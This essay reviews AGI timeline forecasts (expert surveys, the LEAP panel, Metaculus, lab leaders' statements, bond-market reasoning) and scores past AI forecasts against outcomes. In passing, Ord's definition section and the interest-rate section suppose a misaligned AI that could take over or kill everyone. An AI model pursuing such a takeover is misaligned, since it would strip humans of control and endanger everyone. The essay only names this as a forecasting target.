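In a discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% of those invited had taken part, and that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the invitation. Grace's team found similar response rates across most of the groups it could compare, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not reply. Other biases could make the forecast dates too early or too late. People who choose a career in AI may be optimistic about it, which would make the dates too early. The surveys also probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues from which the surveys recruit. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were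 more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. Including more company researchers might therefore make the dates earlier.

The age of the answers is a more serious problem. They date from December 2024, before anyone had used GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by the 2024 survey. Anyone who expects the next survey to move the date earlier again should already treat 2042 as later than researchers' current estimate.

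An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. With so few respondents, and no sign that they represent the field, these percentages could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

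Doubting that current methods will produce AGI is not the same as expecting AGI to arrive late. Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, however, 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but others presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

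### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get more careful answers by questioning the same people repeatedly and scoring their forecasts later. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a large effect, but probably smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

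In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

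The assumption that AGI will come at all is easy to miss, and leaving it out makes AGI seem closer than the experts think. They give an 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, which is approximate because the median answers to two questions don't have to come from the same person. The year by which the experts consider AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

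The definition also pushes the date back. A single occupation in which the best people still outperform AI would delay AGI, even if AI were already doing most scientific research. Most of the panel must also agree, and experts can disagree for a long time about a system that is already in use, as they did over Astra. A sceptic can fairly cite the panel against forecasts of AGI by 2030, but its figures leave a substantial chance of transformative AI much earlier.

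In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities of AGI: 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 50% by 2081. That was before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament also used a different definition of AGI, so the move in the 50% date from 2081 to 2047 is not purely a change of mind.

A dispute about one of LEAP's 2025 questions shows how easily people misread such figures. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The institute reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which left 49% for the moderate scenario between them.

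Yarrow Bouchard, whose own forecast for AGI by the end of 2032 is far below 0.1%, pointed out that the institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality, not how likely each scenario was. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even if they see no chance that a majority will choose it. One of the panel's own forecasters had misread the answers as probabilities and told Bouchard to raise the 0.1% figure because of the survey, but he largely withdrew that advice.

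Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. In Bouchard's reading, AI in the slow scenario could automate much of the work of software engineers, travel agents and customer service staff, so panellists who expected less could only choose "slow" as the best match. Connacher Murphy, who works on the panel, agreed to add the "best matching" qualification to the report.

A defender of the survey replied that the experts had given the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently did not find it too optimistic. Bouchard answered, correctly, that responses to a badly framed question cannot show that the framing did no harm. A panellist with no firm view might put about half on the middle option and split the rest evenly, which would produce almost the same figures.

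Framing especially affects estimates of small probabilities. In the same discussion, participants recalled that titotal had found an anchoring effect in an older survey that changed the answers by a factor of 750,000. Anchoring means that people's answers stay close to a number they have just seen. A survey that offered "1 in 10,000" as an example answer might produce a much lower estimate of the chance of near-term AGI than one that asked for a percentage. The difference between a survey result of 1% and one of 0.1% would therefore need to persist across several wordings before anyone could rely on it.

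### Metaculus and its written rules

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its two main AGI questions list tests that a single system must pass, whereas LEAP's question on AGI depends on the panel's agreement. At the end of July 2026, the forecasters' date for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, and their date for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

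| | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot competition | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which expert judges try to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Does well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam | Averages 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
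| Other skills | Explores every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Builds a complicated model car from its instructions; solves 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |

The model car test may account for much of the four-year difference, because it requires a robot with good hands. An AI without a body could fail this test and still automate a large part of scientific research. Most jobs require remembering last week's work, but a system could pass every test in the table without being able to do so. The tests can therefore be too hard or too easy as a measure of transformative AI.

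Explicit rules also make a forecast depend on whether someone runs the tests. An AI company gains little from building a model car or entering an old chatbot contest, so a system might become able to pass the tests a year or more before anyone proves it.

The Metaculus dates have moved even more than the AI Impacts survey dates. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites a graph in which, within five years, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five.

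### The dates given by laboratory leaders

The heads of AI companies have seen models that outsiders have not, and they usually give earlier dates than outsiders do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. This prediction nearly rules out a later arrival, which takes as much evidence as ruling out an early one.

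Between January and October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved the middle of his forecast range for AGI about five years closer. At Davos in January he expected AGI in five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. In May he said 2030, plus or minus a year. In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

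Hassabis's definition in January was among the most demanding in use. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as requiring all the cognitive abilities of humans, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or to found a new genre of art as Picasso did. Hassabis also required physical intelligence and said that current systems were nowhere near meeting the standard. Marcus shares the definition and agrees with the January forecast. If Hassabis still meant all of this in October, he expects robots with an athlete's control of their bodies by 2029. Perhaps he had an easier standard in mind by then, but Tom's Guide does not give his definition.

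Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and helped devise the universal intelligence equation, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. To pass his proposed test for typical human cognition, a system would have to complete a large set of ordinary cognitive tasks, and teams of people with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weakness.

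Hassabis's January definition resembles Legg's full AGI, which would probably arrive in the early 2030s on Legg's schedule. So either the two colleagues disagree by several years about when AGI will arrive, or they mean different things by "AGI".

At the end of 2011, Legg published a forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast for minimal AGI but thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

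Keeping the same probability for fifteen years implies he has seen a lot of favourable evidence. A 50% chance over seventeen years, spread evenly, is about 4% a year. After fifteen years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the last two would be only about 8%. To still be at 50%, he must have seen evidence about twelve times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. He would have needed less if he had always placed most of the 50% in the last few years. The standard may also have become easier to meet, if minimal AGI is less than what he meant by human-level AI in 2011.

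Inc. Russia reported that Legg raised his estimate to 65% in November 2026, after a series of AI-assisted scientific results. In one of them, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. Independent technical checks had succeeded, but the institute that offers a prize for a proof had not yet accepted it. Moving from 50% to 65% requires evidence about 1.9 times likelier if Legg's forecast comes true than if it doesn't. A modest change is appropriate because the proof is an exceptional intellectual achievement, while minimal AGI depends on ordinary ones, and a system that could prove the hypothesis might still be unable to keep track of a long project at work.

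Hassabis and Legg both work for Google, which benefits when customers, investors and potential employees believe that its technology is about to match the human mind. Legg has also just launched an institute to encourage public discussion of AGI. Hassabis said he had used urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. This does not mean that he made up the date, but people who hear it cannot tell how much his wish to warn them influenced it.

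### What interest rates can show

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so their expectations may deserve more trust than survey answers. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that bond prices show what investors expect from AI. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

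Their argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Suppose that people expect to be far richer in ten years. An extra $100 would then matter little to them, so they would rather spend it now. They save less and borrow more, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract lenders. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save. Either belief, if common enough, should raise real rates, so we don't need to know whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. A standard formula combines the two:

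*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and *ρ* is impatience, the extra value people put on having things sooner. *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *δ* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, *δ* is 0 and people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, *r* is 3%. If they expected growth of 30% a year, *r* would be 31%.

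Real interest rates are much lower than that. In 2025 the American government paid roughly 2% above inflation on ten-year bonds and 2.5% on thirty-year bonds, and it paid less when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were writing. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years. They added that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting that rates would rise.

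The argument works much better against near-certainty than against moderate probabilities. Suppose investors think that, with probability *p*, money will be worthless to them within ten years because they will be either dead or extremely rich. A ten-year bond is then worth (1 − *p*) times its former price, which raises its yearly return by −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 10.

| Probability within ten years | Increase in the ten-year real rate |
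|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.10 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.05 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.9 percentage points |

A real rate of 2% is therefore strong evidence that investors do not put the chance of transformative AI within ten years above 50%. It is weak evidence against a 10% chance, because government borrowing or central-bank policy can easily move real rates by a percentage point. We can't use it to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since nobody knows to within a tenth of a percentage point what the rate would be without AI. The table also exaggerates the effect of a good outcome, because if people became ten times richer, money would keep about a tenth of its value to them when *γ* is 1.

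Some critics deny that interest rates should rise at all. A worker who expects AI to take their job has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. So does someone who thinks that only people who already own wealth will prosper afterwards. If the gains from AI go to a small minority, most savers will not expect to be much richer. These effects weaken the case for higher rates if people expect AI to go well, but not if they expect everyone to die.

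Others doubt that prices contain a considered forecast. A person who expects AI to transform the economy in 2032 can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. If AI kills everyone, the bet never pays. Few people will risk much on those terms, so bond prices could mostly reflect the trades of investors who have never thought about transformative AI. Prices would then be weaker evidence than the answers of experts who have thought about it.

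### Does disagreement call for a broad distribution?

In his March 2026 essay, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason for uncertainty. Someone who predicts a narrow range of dates must believe that equally smart and informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, but Ord says that between equals, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. He therefore recommends a distribution that covers a wide range of years. His own median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years from now, a 10% chance that it will come sooner, and a 10% chance that it will come later or never. He puts the chance within five years at about one in five.

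His other reason is that forecasters with a reputation for firm views are often uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, known for *AI 2027*, gave a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. By American presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard all this would reasonably conclude that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen".

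Experts can also appear to disagree because they are forecasting different events. Suppose one expects AI to do most office tasks between 2028 and 2032, and another expects it to replace every office worker between 2045 and 2055. Someone who combines these into one forecast for "AGI" gets a range of nearly thirty years, although each expert might accept the other's forecast. It would be better to report a separate, narrow distribution for each event.

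| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that does the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% by 2028 |
| Metaculus | A system that passes the tests for weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | In his January definition, all human cognitive abilities and physical intelligence | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
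| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines that could carry out every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

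The forecasters disagree widely about timing, even allowing for their different definitions. If definitions explained the whole gap, harder standards would have later dates. Hassabis's standard is in some ways harder than LEAP's, because it includes physical skills and the greatest achievements of art and science, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. Kokotajlo's standard is close to LEAP's, and his median is also twenty years earlier.

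A commenter objected that Ord's threshold is vague too, since people could argue for years about whether AI is capable of taking over. Ord accepted this but doubted that a precise definition would serve his purpose. If he forecast the year AI could do 99% of remote jobs, the answer might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans, and he would still have to estimate how that year relates to the changes he cares about. His reply is reasonable, but it means part of the width of his distribution comes from the vagueness of the definition and would remain even if he knew exactly what AI will be able to do each year.

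Ord's argument also assumes that all the experts are equally likely to be right, but some are better informed than others. A researcher who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2024, and whose date would have changed by decades if the question had been worded differently, should count for less than someone who has studied AI timelines for years and seen the models of 2026. It is hard to say whether company employees or academics are better informed overall. Employees of the leading companies know more about unreleased systems, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join those companies, and employees often own shares in them. Academics have less to gain from predicting early dates and may know less about the latest models. The divide that Field and colleagues found could reflect better information, self-interest or both, so it does not justify ignoring either group.

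Experts also influence one another, so ten who give the same date may hold only two or three independent opinions. Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 after reading the same METR report on Anthropic. TheZvi complained that they could have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were moving. A researcher who replied to Ord said he usually states a forecast close to his independent view, so that other people don't defer to a number that already includes his deference to them. Most published forecasts don't separate the forecaster's independent view from deference to others.

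These objections change how much weight each expert should get, but they do not narrow the range of estimates. Bouchard rejects deference more completely, arguing that people should change their minds because of reasons and that experts who kept adjusting to one another would all end up with the same number. Bouchard would worry only if no significant share of experts held a similar view. As an example, Bouchard suggested that 10% of experts might give AGI within ten years much less than a 1% chance.

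Ord's approach does give those experts weight, but they have little effect on the result. If 10% of experts say 0.1% and the other 90% say 20%, the average is about 18%. If the proportions are reversed, the average is still 2.1%. To arrive at 0.1%, Bouchard would have to give the people who say 20% almost no weight, which requires a good reason to think they are wrong.

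## How past AI forecasts turned out

A poor track record would be a good reason to give a group of forecasters almost no weight. Nobody has a track record on transformative AI itself, but people have published many forecasts of AI test scores, company revenue and automation for specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### A tournament held before ChatGPT

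In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI's performance on particular tests, and both groups had given low probabilities to the actual results.

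| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised every score. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give about one chance in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the four always occurred together, the chance would be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43.

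The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general habit of doubting new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

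Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2023, 2024 or 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They agreed that if an AI won, observers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of credit. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* calculated that if no AI had won, Christiano's relative weight should have risen by only about 8%. Christiano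 also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds.

Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached. In early 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026, and that question also required the system to be open-source.

### Todd's review of 18 months

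In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts, including his own, with the results. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel that August. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

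| Question | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
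| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other panellists' but still far too low. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

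The heads of AI companies were the main group he found too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Underestimates are easier to find than overestimates in Todd's review, because he was writing in October and several of the forecasts are for the end of 2026. Forecasts that were too low may already have been exceeded, but those that were too high can't be marked wrong until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies could be one of these overestimates.

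"Almost everyone" is also too broad. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, roughly a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
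| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far from typical. People who already expected fast progress overestimated some test results and underestimated others.

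Faulty questions may partly explain the forecasters' one overestimate of a test score. Epoch AI doubted that such questions had held scores to about 80%, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of them were faulty. But the OpenAI audit described earlier found serious flaws in about 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16%, which would limit legitimate scores to about 84%.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of nearly two, partly because the survey showed respondents a figure for OpenAI from August 2024 that was several months out of date. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

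### An open mathematics problem by 2054

The forecasts that AI researchers may have gotten most wrong are about mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. It gave AI an even chance of proving theorems that a top journal would publish within 22 years. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the date for the long-standing problem was about 2054.

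That date had moved later, while the same surveys' date for machines outperforming people at every task had moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042. Both dates could be right, since a machine could be better than any mathematician and still fail at something no mathematician has managed, but a twelve-year wait between them is hard to explain. Different people answered the questions, and in 2023 only about 250 gave dates for any one task.

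Other groups expected a result sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that one quarter of these experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035 for an AI to solve one independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", was one of the few who expected it as soon as it seems to have happened.

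In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody has independently verified the proof, and Todd says that formal validation could take several years. He also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but this claim also comes from OpenAI.

The same proof would count differently under each question. If it is correct, the 2054 date was about 28 years too late, because that survey was only about when AI would be able to produce such a proof. The Metaculus question would stay open until a journal published the proof. The expert panel's question might resolve without Navier-Stokes, since Claude's help with a mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as substantial assistance once the experts accept that proof. Until someone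 checks the proofs, the olympiad result and FrontierMath are the strongest evidence that researchers underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

### Predictions of rapid automation

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would take over the work of radiologists within five years. Nine years later, radiologists' jobs showed no sign of disappearing. Reading scans is only part of their work, so a hospital may still need as many radiologists as before even if a program reads scans well.

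Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. By September, AI was not writing 90% of the world's code. Amodei later said that it was doing so within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic worked with, but he qualified that claim when Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, pressed him on it.

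Some listeners think Amodei meant Anthropic's code from the start, because he introduced the prediction with the words "what we are finding". Others think he meant programming as a profession, because he would have had no reason to mention other companies when defending a claim about his own. The second reading fits his words better. On either reading, he expected programmers to keep choosing designs and to become more productive until AI took over those parts of the work too. He did not predict that they would lose their jobs that year.

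Many executives and engineers at driverless-car companies expected their cars to be widespread years ago, and some of those companies, such as Cruise, have since closed. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the work was still "nowhere near done". Waymo has published safety data that its supporters read as proof that its taxis are much safer than human drivers. That can be true in the selected areas where the taxis run even if the cars still can't handle most driving.

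Each of these forecasters saw AI doing well at the central task of a job and expected it to take over the whole job soon. They made the same mistake, but three famous failures don't show how common it is, because people remember them for having failed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, gives a less selective list. It has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These are the report's own grades, and it didn't state probabilities for its predictions. Without them, nobody can tell whether 48% correct is good, since a forecaster who makes only bold predictions should often be wrong.

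### How AI 2027 has fared

The *AI 2027* scenario contains enough dates and numbers to be checked against actual progress. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction, the report estimates the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. The overall figure for 2025 was about 65%.

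The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October.

The grade for the time horizon forecast depends heavily on which projection the grader uses. METR's 80% horizon rose at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation in which AI develops as fast as in the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained an error.

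The prediction about how much AI speeds up software research did badly for a different reason. The AI Futures Project overestimated the speed-up that already existed when it wrote the scenario, which was before METR published its study of programmers who worked more slowly with AI. The group later estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally believed it to be at the start of that year.

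Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, which mostly kept pace. Progress across all 15 averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories, which gives 58% to 66%, because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what they will achieve with it. This is sensible, but the choice affects the dates. The scenario came out in April 2025, and its AI starts taking over its own development 21 months later, at the beginning of 2027. At 84% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 25, which moves the date to May 2027, and at 58% they become 36, which moves it to April 2028.

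The group graded its own work, though unfavorably. By October 2026 the pace had improved to between 70% and 90%, according to Todd. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

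### Test scores and the economy

Most panels since 2022 have underestimated AI's test scores, though the AI Digest's respondents did not. Many people conclude from this record that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The conclusion about test scores may not hold for earlier years. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

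Forecast accuracy varied across the quantities in the second part. Forecasters underestimated revenue every time and slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The overestimates came mainly from prominent individuals who predicted the end of whole occupations, and from those who expected the public to be more worried.

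AI revenue can beat every forecast without affecting GDP because it started so small. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, about 0.1% of the world economy. If their revenue grew 4.8-fold in each of the next two years, as the industry's did in 2025, it would reach 2%. Nobody knows whether it will, but the lack of an effect on GDP so far is what one would expect either way.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. The failed predictions of automation fit this view better than revenue does, because customers pay for models that they find useful. A tool that helps workers can earn a great deal before it replaces any of them.

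### From short-range accuracy to transformative AI

So far, accuracy in predicting next year's test scores has not correlated with any particular view of the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress toward it.

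AI researchers don't seem to connect their forecasts for specific tasks closely with their forecasts for when machines will outperform people at every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the expected date for outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier.

Scoring the surveys is also difficult. Researchers surveyed in 2016 looked well calibrated on the first milestones to come due, but graders disagreed about which ones AI had reached. For example, they disagreed about whether AI wrote good enough Python code using the method the question specified. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suspected that the researchers had been lucky. He pointed out that respondents in 2022 had estimated five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached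 within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached.

These results should have little direct effect on someone who gives AGI within a decade a 0.1% chance. Doubling the odds, as Christiano planned to do after an olympiad gold, would raise 0.1% only to 0.2%, and a sceptic who thinks competition mathematics has little to do with AGI should move less. The indirect effect is larger, because the results also affect how much the sceptic should trust their own argument. Superforecasters, who have the best-documented records, gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later. A sceptic who would say 10% if their main argument failed has to be at least 99% sure of that argument to stay at 0.1%. It is hard to be that sure about what will be difficult for AI when careful people have recently been so wrong about it.

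Sceptics and most people who expect AGI by 2030 predicted no upheaval in the economy by 2026, so the success of that prediction does not favour either side.

A 90% forecast of near-term transformative AI is vulnerable to delay. If events that company leaders expect in six months take up to 18, their timescales may be too short by up to a factor of three. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Tripling those three years would move the date to the end of 2033. The pattern for six-month predictions may not hold for longer ones, but delays of that size would be enough for a 90% forecast for 2028 to fail. A 90% forecast for 2036 could still be right if it concerns what AI can do. If it requires AI to have replaced most workers, the experience with radiologists and drivers is a strong reason to choose a lower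 probability.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, whereas if he has not, the superforecasters' probability for the outcome will have been only 1.09 times the experts'.
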